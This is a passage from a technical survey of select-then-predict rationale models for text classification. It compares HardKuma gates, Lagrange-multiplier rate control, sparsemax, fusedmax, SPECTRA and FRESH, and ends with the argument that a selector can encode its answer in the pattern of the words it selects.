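$$k=F^{-1}(u;a,b),\qquad t=\gamma+(\zeta-\gamma)k,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,t))$$

With the range from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, every k below 1/12 gives a gate of exactly 0 and every k above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The cumulative function supplies both probabilities:

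$$P(z=0)=F\!\left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right),\qquad P(z=1)=1-F\!\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)$$

When a = b = 0.5, the distribution is U-shaped. The gate is exactly 0 with probability 1 − √(1 − √(1/12)) ≈ 0.157 and exactly 1 with probability √(1 − √(11/12)) ≈ 0.206. In the remaining 64% of draws, it is between 0 and 1.

A uniform draw of u = 0.05 gives k = (1 − 0.95²)² = 0.0095. Stretching moves this to −0.089, and clipping sets the gate to 0. With u = 0.5, k is 0.5625 and the gate is 0.575. With u = 0.9, k is 0.980, the stretched value is 1.076, and the gate is 1.

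Both shape parameters receive a gradient when the gate is strictly between 0 and 1. With u fixed at 0.5, increasing a from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the gate from 0.575 to 0.643, while increasing b by the same amount instead lowers it to 0.463. A draw clipped to 0 or 1 gives no gradient through the prediction loss, as with hard-concrete gates.

At a = b = 0.5, a HardKuma gate has about the same probabilities of being 0, 1 or in between as a hard-concrete gate with log α = 0. But a hard-concrete gate learns only log α, whereas HardKuma can also learn how often the gate for each word falls between 0 and 1. This happens in 96% of draws at a = b = 2, but in only 35% at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

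### One sentence through the model

Suppose the input is "A dull but gorgeous film" and the model has to choose one of five classes from very negative to very positive. The selector reads the sentence in both directions with a recurrent network, as in the 2016 model. Two small layers then turn its state at each word into that word's a and b, using a function whose output is always positive. The values in this table are invented, but the probabilities and gates follow from them:

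| Word | a | b | Exactly 0 | Exactly 1 | Draw u | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 78% | 1% | 0.6 | 0 |
| dull | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 78% | 0.3 | 1 |
| but | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 21% | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| gorgeous | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 78% | 0.8 | 1 |
| film | 0.1 | 1 | 78% | 1% | 0.7 | 0 |

The model multiplies each word's original vector by its gate. The predictor, which has its own recurrent network, receives a vector of zeros for "A" and "film", the full vectors for "dull" and "gorgeous", and a shrunken vector for "but". It reads the sequence in both directions, joins the two final states and outputs a probability for each class. The gradient of the loss passes back through the predictor, the gates and the formula for k to the selector's weights, so each gate between 0 and 1 gets its own gradient.

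The predictor still runs a step for each zeroed word, so it can in principle detect where words were removed, but not which words they were.

Bastings and colleagues also penalise the length of the selection and its number of switches, using averages over the draws as Louizos and colleagues did:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{words}]=\sum_i \big(1-P(z_i=0)\big)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{switches}]=\sum_i \Big[P(z_i=0)\big(1-P(z_{i+1}=0)\big)+\big(1-P(z_i=0)\big)P(z_{i+1}=0)\Big]$$

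For this sentence, the expected number of selected words is 0.22 + 0.99 + 0.84 + 0.99 + 0.22 = 3.27, or 65% of the text. The expected number of switches is 1.88, mostly from the two ends, where a usually shut gate is next to a usually open one. "But" adds little because both its neighbours are usually open.

The second formula assumes that the gates are independent given the text. In the model for beer reviews, another recurrent network makes each gate depend on those already drawn, so the averages have to be computed along one sampled sequence of gates.

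### Setting the selection rate in advance

Instead of fixing λ₁, the price per word, Bastings and colleagues let training adjust it. If R is the expected selection rate and r the target, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\theta_s,\,\theta_p}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{prediction loss}]+\lambda\,(R-r)$$

λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training changes the two networks' weights to lower the total. It changes λ to raise the total, by a step proportional to R − r. If the target is 10% and the model selects 30% of words, λ rises by 0.2 times the step size at every update, which increases the penalty for each selected word. If the rate drops to 8%, λ falls by 0.02 times the step size. λ doesn't change when the rate is on target. In Bastings and colleagues' formulation, λ can become negative, which rewards the model for selecting more words. The target applies to the average length, so individual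 texts can have longer or shorter rationales.

*Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over penalties throughout deep learning, points out that a fixed penalty is the constrained method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. But some selection rates may be unreachable with any fixed penalty. Suppose a model's loss is 0 with all gates open, 0.6 with half of them open and 0.9 with a tenth open. If the penalty is c for opening all the gates and proportionally less for opening fewer, the three totals are c, 0.6 + 0.5c and 0.9 + 0.1c. The total is lowest with all gates open when c is below 1, and with a tenth open when c is above 1. No value of c makes half the best choice, but a constraint can require that at most half the gates be open.

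Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, found this kind of jump in practice. They put hard-concrete gates on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and trained it on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. More than 80% of the gates stayed open as they raised the fixed penalty through several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly fell below 40%. With a multiplier, the share of open gates ended close to whatever target they set.

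They also got results on ResNet-50, where Gale and colleagues had failed. On ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, these were the shares of open gates and the error rates with one target for the whole network:

| Target | Gates open | Weights left at test time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | – | 100% | 23.9% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.1% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 25.5% |
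| 50% | 50.2% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 29.7% |

The multiplier only partly explains these results. Gallego-Posada and colleagues also raised the gates' learning rate and exempted the gates from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They say these two changes made it possible to train sparse ResNets without ruining accuracy. In the ImageNet runs, each gate also controlled a whole group of weights, which is easier than gating every weight separately.

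The multiplier adds up every violation since training began, so it is still high when the model reaches the target and keeps pushing the model below it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the target is met. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses a method from control engineering, where a controller responds to the current error as well as the accumulated one. Its experiments include ResNet-18 with 30% to 90% sparsity. The multiplier can also oscillate without settling, though Gallego-Posada and colleagues found that the oscillations faded quickly in their own runs.

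The evidence on text is more mixed. On beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues matched their target selection rates exactly. In a model that compares two sentences, they used HardKuma gates to keep 10% of the links between words, and the model kept 8.5%. When they combined the multiplier with yes-or-no draws, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, retrained HardKuma on five datasets to compare it with their own method. They had to tune the multiplier's settings carefully for each dataset, and even then some runs selected nothing. The length of the rationales varied a lot during training. The common practice of stopping when the validation score no longer improved often produced a model that selected almost the whole text, so they always trained for the maximum number of passes. They still found HardKuma much easier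 to tune than the variants of the 2016 model, and they suspect that control over length and less noisy gradients both helped.

So the user can choose a rate directly, but some tuning remains. In the beer experiments, the multiplier controlled only the number of words selected. Bastings and colleagues picked the penalty on switches by hand, from four values between 0.0001 and 0.0004.

### Partly open gates at test time

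After training, Bastings and colleagues remove the noise and compare the probabilities that each word's gate is exactly 0, exactly 1, or in between. If 0 or 1 is most likely, the gate takes that value. Otherwise, it takes the mean of the underlying Kumaraswamy distribution.

In the example sentence, the gates for "A" and "film" are 0, and those for "dull" and "gorgeous" are 1. The gate for "but" is most likely to fall between 0 and 1, with a probability of 64%, so it takes the mean value, 0.53. Three of the five gates (60%) are open, compared with 65% under the training formula.

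The two rates can differ by more than this. For a word with a = 0.1 and b = 0.35, the gate is exactly 0 in 41% of training draws, between 0 and 1 in 40%, and exactly 1 in 19%. The rule closes the gate at test time, although it was at least partly open in 59% of the draws. Hard-concrete gates deviate in the opposite direction.

Guerreiro and Martins found that the rule for selecting words was critical to HardKuma's performance. Jain and colleagues had forced every model to keep a fixed number of words, either the highest-scoring ones or the best continuous stretch. HardKuma did badly when Guerreiro and Martins imposed the same limit, probably because its predictor was trained on rationales whose length varies with the text. Comparisons that fix the length may therefore understate HardKuma's performance.

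The gates that Bastings and colleagues present as a way to make binary selections can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.53. Words with a gate of zero are still guaranteed to be excluded, but the remaining words can be included at partial strength. Multiplying the vector for "but" by 0.53 shortens it without changing its direction, so the predictor can still identify the word. Unless the display includes the gate values, a reader who sees "dull but gorgeous" highlighted can't tell that "but" was included at about half strength.

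Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero gate as selected. This is the safe convention because every word passed to the predictor then appears in the rationale. But a partly open gate carries more information than whether a word was selected. The predictor can also use the gate's size, which the selector computed from the whole text, including the words it excluded. Rounding every gate to 0 or 1 at test time would remove this extra information, but it would also give the predictor inputs unlike those it trained on.

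### Agreement with annotators on beer reviews

Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their own reimplementation of the 2016 model, which they call Bernoulli, the statistical name for its yes-or-no draws. They tuned both models to select similar amounts of text and chose the final versions by their loss on separate validation data. They measured precision in the same way as Lei and colleagues:

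| Aspect | Selection rate | Bernoulli, reimplemented | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

The improvement is largest for palate, where the share of selected words outside the right sentences falls from 19.5% to 10.2%. For look, it falls from 5.2% to 1.9%. The reimplemented baseline scores within 1.5 points of the original on every aspect, so it is not a weakened version.

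It's harder to tell what caused the improvement. HardKuma differed from the Bernoulli model in its gates, its gradients and how it controlled the length of the selected text. It also had more freedom in tuning, since Bastings and colleagues chose its switch penalty separately, while the Bernoulli model's switch penalty was always twice its penalty per selected word. The beer experiment doesn't include a hard-concrete selector with the same multiplier, which would have shown whether the Kumaraswamy distribution itself helps.

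Precision is as lenient a measure here as it was in the 2016 experiment, but the sentiment treebank also allows a word-by-word check. When about a quarter of the text was selected, HardKuma dropped relatively more of the neutral words than the Bernoulli model did. This is a good sign, because most neutral words probably don't affect the sentiment of a sentence.

Guerreiro and Martins provide some independent support. On hotel reviews rated for location, HardKuma's overlap with the annotators' rationales averaged 0.52 out of 1, while no other method they tried, including their own, averaged more than 0.37. They trained HardKuma from five random starting points, and its results on beer reviews varied far more than one would guess from a single row of precision figures.

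### HardKuma in later models

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, used HardKuma gates in a longer pipeline called RExC. One set of gates selects parts of the input, either words or image patches. A second network generates statements of background knowledge about those parts, and another set of gates selects among the statements. A language model then writes an explanation in ordinary sentences, and the last layer gives the answer.

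In one example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The gates pick out "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes", and the knowledge network adds that a bicycle race requires bikes. Selecting words this way improved the written explanations. On a task about which of two sentences defies common sense, human judges scored the full model's explanations at 87.3 out of 100, compared with 67.2 for the model without gates on the input.

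However, RExC gives up some of what Bastings and colleagues wanted. It uses fixed penalties instead of a multiplier, so the user can't set the selection rate directly. It counts a part of the input as selected only if its gate is exactly 1. Most importantly, the layer that makes the prediction also receives a representation of the whole input, so RExC loses the guarantee that words outside the rationale can't affect the prediction.

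Other researchers have used the HardKuma distribution for things other than words. *Learnt Sparsification for Interpretable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to switch the links of a graph on and off. *LycheeDecode* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make language models faster on long texts. A few attention heads attend to the whole text and select the most important tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other heads attend only to selected tokens. During training, a HardKuma gate on each head mixes the two kinds of attention, and a multiplier pushes the number of full-attention heads towards 32. After training, heads whose average gate value is above 0.5 attend to the full text, and the rest attend only to selected tokens. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the model produces each new token up to 2.7 times as fast.

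The assignment of heads is the same for every text and is meant for speed rather than explanation. But Lin and colleagues compared HardKuma and hard-concrete gates in the same system, which had not been done for beer reviews. They trained the gates either to find a password hidden in a long text or to answer questions that require several facts, then tested the model on a collection of long-text tasks. HardKuma averaged 33.1 after the password task and 31.1 after the questions, while hard-concrete gates averaged 32.1 and 30.3. HardKuma's advantage was about one point in both cases, half as much as its score fell when it was trained on the questions instead of the password task.

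## The case for selection without sampling

HardKuma and hard-concrete gates differ mainly in the kind of noise they use, but Guerreiro and Martins object to using noise at all. With random gates, the predictor gets a different mask each time it processes the same text, and two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can select different words. The noise is also absent at test time, when HardKuma and the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues both use a fixed rule. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, list sampling first among six faults of such models.

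The alternative to sampling is to compute the mask from the selector's scores with a fixed formula. The formula has to produce exact zeros, so that unselected words can't reach the predictor, and have usable gradients.

### Sparsemax and fusedmax

Attention layers normally use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. None of the weights is ever exactly 0. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can output zeros:

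$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s)=\arg\min_{z\in\Delta}\ \|z-s\|^2,\qquad z_i=\max(0,\ s_i-\tau)$$

Here s is the list of scores, and Δ is the set of all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Sparsemax picks the list in Δ closest to s. It does this by subtracting the same threshold τ from every score and setting negative results to 0, with τ chosen so that the remaining weights add up to 1.

Suppose the text is "gorgeous color overall" and the selector scores the words 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. If all three words stayed, the threshold τ subtracted from each score would have to be 0.17 for the weights to sum to 1, but then "overall" would get a negative weight. Its weight is therefore set to 0, and τ for the other two words is (1.2 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10.

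The gradient is just as simple. If the score of "gorgeous" rises by 0.1, its weight rises by 0.05 and the weight of "color" falls by 0.05. While the weight of "overall" is 0, it gets no gradient through its own score. Stochastic gates use noise to solve this problem. It should matter less here, because the same network scores every word in every text, so training on other words can raise the score of "overall" enough to give it a nonzero weight again.

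*The Explanation Game* (2020) treats the words with nonzero sparsemax weights as the explanation. Guerreiro and Martins built a select-then-predict model on the same idea. Their model multiplies the original word vectors by the weights, so words with zero weight are guaranteed to be excluded from the predictor's input.

But the designer can't fix how many words sparsemax selects, because that depends on the gaps between the scores. If "gorgeous" scored 2, it would get all the weight. If "overall" scored 0.6, all three words would get some weight. Dividing the scores by a constant below 1, called the temperature, widens the gaps and makes the selection sparser, but the selector can cancel this by learning smaller scores. The weights also have to add up to 1, so selecting more words leaves less weight for each.

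Sparsemax has no preference for phrases either. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, added one with fusedmax, which uses the fused lasso from the 2016 model:

$$\mathrm{fusedmax}(s)=\arg\min_{z\in\Delta}\ \tfrac12\|z-s\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_{i+1}-z_i|$$

Fusedmax can provably be computed exactly in two steps: smooth the scores by pulling neighbouring ones closer together, then apply sparsemax. With λ at 0.4, smoothing turns the three scores into 0.8, 0.8 and −0.1, and sparsemax gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both words in "gorgeous color" now have equal weight. With λ at 1, smoothing makes all three scores 0.5, and every word gets a third of the weight. This can happen because the fusedmax penalty is lowest when all the weights are equal, and fusedmax lacks the 2016 model's penalty on each selected word, which would counteract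 this.

This happened in practice. Guerreiro and Martins trained each method from five random starting points on five datasets: film sentences from the sentiment treebank, short news articles (AgNews), longer film reviews (IMDB), beer reviews rated for look, and hotel reviews rated for location. This is the average share of words selected, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| Dataset | Sparsemax | Fusedmax | HardKuma |
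|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 17% (13–23) | 60% (14–100) | 15% (12–19) |
| News | 13% (11–15) | 32% (10–66) | 19% (18–19) |
| IMDB | 2% (2–3) | 2% (1–2) | 3% (2–3) |
| Beer | 11% (9–13) | 26% (3–98) | 8% (0–17) |
| Hotels | 3% (2–4) | 4% (1–8) | 9% (7–12) |

Fusedmax selected anywhere from 3% to 98% of a beer review, depending on the random start. Sparsemax's selection rate was steady on each dataset, but no one had set that rate. It kept about three words of an average film sentence and four of an average news item, so it may select a roughly fixed number of words rather than a fixed share.

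### Choosing two words under a budget

Guerreiro and Martins wanted a deterministic selector with a length limit and a preference for phrases. In their method, SPECTRA, the selector gives each word a score s<sub>i</sub>, each pair of adjacent selected words earns a bonus r, and the selection can contain at most B words. The best mask is the solution of

$$\max_{z\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i s_i z_i+r\sum_i z_i z_{i+1}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i z_i\le B$$

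In the text "nice color but bland", the words score 1.5, 1.1, −1.0 and 1.2. The model can select up to two words and gets a bonus of 0.2 if they are adjacent. "Nice" and "bland" have the highest scores and total 2.7. "Nice color" totals 2.6, or 2.8 with the bonus, so the model selects that phrase.

This can't be trained as it stands. If the score of "color" rises from 1.10 to 1.11, the best mask is still "nice color", so the gradient is zero, just as it was for random yes-or-no draws. Niculae and Martins (2020), in *LP-SparseMAP*, solve the problem by allowing mixtures of masks and subtracting a quadratic term:

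$$\max_{z}\ \mathrm{score}(z)-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$$

Now z can be any weighted average of masks that respect the budget, and score(z) is the same weighted average of their scores. The quadratic term penalizes putting all the weight on one mask, so masks with similar scores share the weight, while masks that score much worse get exactly zero.

In the example, the solution gives "nice color" a weight of 53%, "nice" with "bland" 43%, and "color" with "bland" 3%. Adding up the masks that contain each word gives these gates:

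| Word | Score | Best single mask | LP-SparseMAP gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 1.5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| color | 1.1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| but | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| bland | 1.2 | 0 | 0.47 |

If the score of "color" rises by 0.03, its gate rises by 0.02, and the gates of "nice" and "bland" each fall by 0.01. The selector therefore gets a gradient for all three words without sampling.

To find the mixture, the algorithm only has to call a routine that returns the best single mask for a given list of scores. It calls the routine repeatedly with adjusted scores and keeps the few masks that make up the mixture. In SPECTRA, the routine goes through the text from left to right. At each word, it records the best total score for every combination of how many words have been selected and whether the last one was. For a 145-word review and a budget of 14 words, this takes a few thousand steps. The backward pass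 reuses quantities from the forward pass, so computing the gradient adds little work.

Niculae and Martins designed the layer for more complicated structures, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence, where several constraints overlap. For these, it solves each constraint separately, averages the answers where they disagree, and repeats. In one test, a network had to predict how many arguments each operator takes in bracketed expressions like "max 2 9". Limiting each item in the tree to five links raised accuracy from 68.7% to 82.8%, so a budget can improve a network's accuracy as well as shorten its explanation.

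The hard budget limits the sum of the gates, so during training it can let through more words than its value. In the example, the gates sum to 2, but three words are at least partly open. Guerreiro and Martins reduce this partial opening by dividing the scores by a temperature between 0.05 and 0.2 during training and by 0.001 at test time. If we divide the example's scores and bonus by 0.2, the gates become 1, 0.75, 0 and 0.25. With 0.001, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A reader who sees "nice color" highlighted at test time can therefore assume that the predictor received both words at full strength, which isn't a safe assumption with HardKuma or sparsemax. But the predictor was trained on partly open gates, so training and testing still differ even without sampling.

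A budget also applies to each text separately, whereas HardKuma's multiplier controls only the average on the training data. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that HardKuma's selection rate on unfamiliar kinds of text depended on the training dataset. In some cases, the model kept the same number of words as before rather than the same share.

### Five runs of each method

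Guerreiro and Martins compared the selections with the passages that annotators marked in the beer and hotel reviews. The score is token F1, which is 1 if the model selects exactly the marked words and 0 if there is no overlap. It measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The table gives the mean and range over five runs. The "concrete" model is the 2016 design trained with a smooth approximation of the coin flip instead of REINFORCE.

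| Method | Sampling | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model, highest-scoring words | yes | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
| 2016 model, one stretch | yes | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) |
| Concrete, one stretch | yes | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) |
| HardKuma | yes | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Sparsemax | no | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| Fusedmax | no | 0.39 (0.29–0.53) | 0.25 (0.09–0.31) |
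| SPECTRA | no | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

The beer column is the best evidence for SPECTRA. HardKuma's best run scored 0.90, higher than any of SPECTRA's, but its worst scored 0.00, presumably because it was one of the runs that selected nothing. Excluding that run wouldn't close the gap, because HardKuma's mean was 0.37, so its other three runs must have averaged about 0.32, well below SPECTRA's worst.

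Prediction error would not have revealed the bad runs. HardKuma's squared error on the beer reviews never rose above 0.020, and a network that read the full text averaged 0.019, so a run that selected nothing apparently predicted the ratings about as well as that network. Lei and colleagues had reached 0.0087 with the full text, which suggests that the networks in this comparison learned little about the ratings. It is unclear how much the overlap scores would change with more accurate networks.

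On hotel reviews, HardKuma was clearly ahead, and its worst run matched SPECTRA's average. Part of the difference comes from how many words each method selected. The annotators marked about 10% of the words, and HardKuma kept 9%, while SPECTRA had a budget of 15%. A model that selects 15% of the words, including all the marked ones, can score at most 0.8. Sparsemax kept only 3% of each hotel review, so it could not have reached 0.5. SPECTRA also tends to skip words like "the" and "of", which the annotators included because they marked whole sentences.

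In this comparison, noisy gradients look like a bigger problem than random masks as such. The original REINFORCE model's scores on film sentences ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 when it kept the highest-scoring words. HardKuma also samples, but its five runs scored between 0.80 and 0.81, and SPECTRA's scored between 0.79 and 0.81. On hotels, the ranges were 0.88 to 0.92 for HardKuma and 0.90 to 0.92 for SPECTRA. (HardKuma's published means for news and IMDB lie outside their own ranges, so those results can't be used.) When the task was to link words across two sentences, Guerreiro and Martins found that the random method varied no more than the deterministic ones.

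The concrete model's beer score was steadier than SPECTRA's, but this may not be a good sign. Three of the sampling variants that select one stretch of text had the same maximum score, 0.42. That could happen if they all defaulted to the same part of each review, such as the opening, where many reviewers describe how the beer looks.

SPECTRA is also slower. One pass through the IMDB training data took 600 seconds, compared with 120 each for HardKuma and sparsemax. On the short sentences about films, SPECTRA took 20 seconds, HardKuma 18 and sparsemax 15.

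Guerreiro and Martins were testing their own method, and Martins also co-developed sparsemax and LP-SparseMAP. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) ran an independent comparison in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, using six datasets and again five runs each. When the test texts came from the same period as the training texts, SPECTRA's scores varied more across runs than HardKuma's on five of the six datasets. On five-star restaurant reviews from Yelp, the standard deviation was 6.5 points for SPECTRA and 0.5 for HardKuma. On digital music reviews from Amazon, HardKuma scored 65.8, close to the 66.4 of a network that read the full text, while SPECTRA scored only 43.0.

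This evidence against SPECTRA is weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues used a constraint that Guerreiro and Martins had applied only to linking words across two sentences, instead of the word budget. Low variation can also be a bad sign. On a fact-checking dataset, HardKuma had a standard deviation of 0.0 and an F1 of about 10 out of 100, which suggests that every run gave nearly the same answer to every question. It also kept between 11% and 79% of the text, depending on the dataset and test period. *CREST* (2023), which uses SPECTRA to study the effect of altered training sentences, reports a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over five runs on a standard sentence-pair dataset.

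### Training the two networks one after the other

Jain and colleagues avoid the problem of gradients through the mask by giving up joint training. Their method is called FRESH, for "Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding", and has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts, and use it to give every word an importance score. The score can come from the classifier's attention weights, from its gradients, or from any other post-hoc method.
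2. Cut each text down to a fixed length. With a rate of 20%, a 145-word review keeps either its 29 highest-scoring words or the 29-word stretch with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier from the beginning on the shortened texts. At test time, it sees only shortened texts too.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful. Attention weights are a doubtful explanation of the first classifier, but here they only determine which words are removed. The second classifier doesn't receive the removed words, so the exclusion guarantee holds.

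Each step is ordinary supervised training, with no penalties to balance and no gradient to estimate. Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the 2016 model over five runs, with all the networks built on BERT. These are the F1 scores when both methods keep the highest-scoring words and FRESH uses attention:

| Dataset | Text kept | 2016 model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 20% | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
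| News | 20% | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Clinical trials | 10% | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

With FRESH, the gap between the best and worst run on film sentences shrank from 37 points to 2. FRESH was less steady when it kept one continuous stretch of each clinical trial report, with scores ranging from 0.59 to 0.73.

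As in the 2016 model, the exclusion guarantee doesn't explain why FRESH selects a particular passage. That choice depends on the first classifier, which reads the whole text and is as opaque as any other.

FRESH's results also depend heavily on the scoring method. Zhao and colleagues ran it on the same texts with three ways of scoring words: attention scaled by its gradient, DeepLift (which compares each unit's activity with a reference value), and the input multiplied by its gradient. On the Yelp reviews, the F1 scores were 56.5, 52.2 and 43.4. On the music reviews they were 63.6, 70.9 and 51.2, so the best method changed with the dataset. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) found that FRESH with DeepLift scored 97.1 on its version of the Yelp data, slightly above the full-text model's 96.9. All these versions of FRESH have the same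 exclusion guarantee, but they can select different words as the reason for the same answer.

The selected words don't always help people much either. In a test by Jain and colleagues, people who saw FRESH's continuous passages got 69% of the reading-comprehension questions right, barely more than with random passages (65%). The difference was larger for film reviews, at 92% with FRESH's passages and 84% with random ones.

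Brinner and Zarrieß removed the sampling in another way, using a single network that classifies the full text and outputs a mask for each class. To train the masks, they blend each word's vector with a blank one in proportion to its mask value and feed the result back into the same network. Training favours masks that let the network predict the class from the kept words but not from the rest. The classifier itself trains only on unaltered text. On film reviews it scored 0.975, compared with 0.965 for a standard classifier and 0.930 for their version of the 2016 model. But the mask values never reach exactly 0, and the prediction comes from the whole text, so the method can't guarantee that excluded words have no effect on the prediction. Its masks are closer to a post-hoc explanation that the network learns to produce.

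### How much tuning can recover

Defenders of random gates can reply that some of these comparisons test how carefully someone tuned the gates. Two groups reran HardKuma on the same film sentences and got very different results. Jain and colleagues used the default settings from the published code, forced the selection to a fixed length, and got an average F1 of about 0.6. On news, their five runs ranged from 0.18 to 0.80. Guerreiro and Martins tuned HardKuma carefully, used its own test-time rule, and got 0.80 on the film sentences, which equals SPECTRA's score and is 0.01 below FRESH's.

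The experiments differed in architecture as well as tuning. Jain and colleagues put HardKuma on top of BERT and trained only the top two layers. They suspect that setting word vectors to zero disrupts a network whose lower layers can't adapt. Guerreiro and Martins used recurrent networks, as Bastings and colleagues had. Still, the poor scores in the FRESH comparison aren't a fair measure of what HardKuma can do.

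The deterministic methods also need some tuning. For SPECTRA, Guerreiro and Martins searched by hand over three temperatures, two bonus sizes and several learning rates. FRESH needs a scoring method and a way of cutting the text. None of these choices is as delicate as balancing the two penalties of the 2016 model.

Tuning closes most of HardKuma's gap in accuracy, but it didn't make the selections reliable. The carefully tuned version produced the runs with empty selections on beer reviews, and the prediction error didn't reveal them. Anyone who trains HardKuma has to check the selected words, and probably train the model more than once, before using those words as explanations.

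## The case that a selection does not explain a prediction

Even if a selector picks the same words in every training run, readers may not learn why it picked them. The exclusion guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector has access to the whole text, so it can compute the answer itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words. In this case, called encoding, the predictor gets the answer from the pattern of the selection, regardless of what the selected words mean. The selector then makes the real decision, and the rationale reveals nothing about how it reached the answer.

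### The first word, or the first two

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, make the objection concrete with a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative in three steps:

1. An ordinary network reads the full text and predicts positive or negative.
2. The selector keeps the first word if that prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
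3. The predictor trains on the kept words and learns to reproduce the first network's predictions.

For "A dull but gorgeous film", the rationale is "A" if the first network classifies the sentence as positive and "A dull" if it classifies it as negative. The predictor can match the full-text network's accuracy just by counting the selected words. The selection is very short and the model keeps the exclusion guarantee, but the rationale is useless as an explanation.

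Readers would soon stop accepting "A" as a reason, so Zheng and colleagues disguise the signal. In this version, the selector keeps the three most positive words in the text if the first network predicted positive, and the three most negative if it predicted negative. It finds them by comparing word vectors with a prepared list of positive and negative words. For a mixed review, it might select "gorgeous", "funny" and "charming", or "dull", "slow" and "bland", and either set would look like a good reason. But the first network may have based its prediction on something else, such as the director's name.

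In the last step, a single new network can learn to imitate the first network and the selector together. The resulting model has one selector followed by one predictor, as in the models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues, so no one can tell from its architecture that it was built this way.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale is only as understandable as the selector that produces it. People who understood the selector could spot the hidden classifier and reject the model. Without that understanding, trusting the rationale is no better than trusting a black box's prediction. They compare the rationale to the last internal layer of an image classifier, which also condenses the input and fully determines the output. Nobody offers that layer as an explanation, because an opaque network computes it.

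The comparison is a little unfair, since a person can read six words but not a long list of numbers. And a model built to cheat shows only that the architecture allows cheating. Ordinary training might never produce such a model.

### One pixel is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give reasons to expect that it does. They studied two select-then-predict methods that work on images and tables as well as text. L2X, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, uses the concrete distribution to draw at most k features, where the user chooses k. INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, makes an independent yes-or-no draw for every feature and adds an L0 penalty. Both train the selector and the predictor together, and both fit the same objective:

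$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the mask, and m(x, s) is the input with a blank marker in place of every dropped feature. The first term rewards the predictor for giving the right label a high probability. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, whereas L2X sets a fixed limit. The objective is nearly the same as that of the 2016 model, without the penalty on switches.

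In their first lemma, Jethani and colleagues assume that the input fully determines the label and that there are no more classes than features. They show that the best joint solution then selects at most one feature for any input.

The proof relies on counting masks. With D features, there is one empty mask and D masks that keep a single feature, so up to D + 1 classes can each have their own mask. The selector classifies the input and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor looks up the class for that mask. Its predictions are perfect, so a solution that selects more features can't predict any better and has a higher penalty. The ten classes of handwritten digits need only ten masks, and a 784-pixel image allows 785.

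The problem remains when labels are noisy. The selector then has to pass on a probability instead of a class, which takes one mask for each possible probability. With two classes and probabilities in whole percentages, that is 101 masks, so selecting a single pixel is still enough. Selecting up to two pixels allows 307,721 masks.

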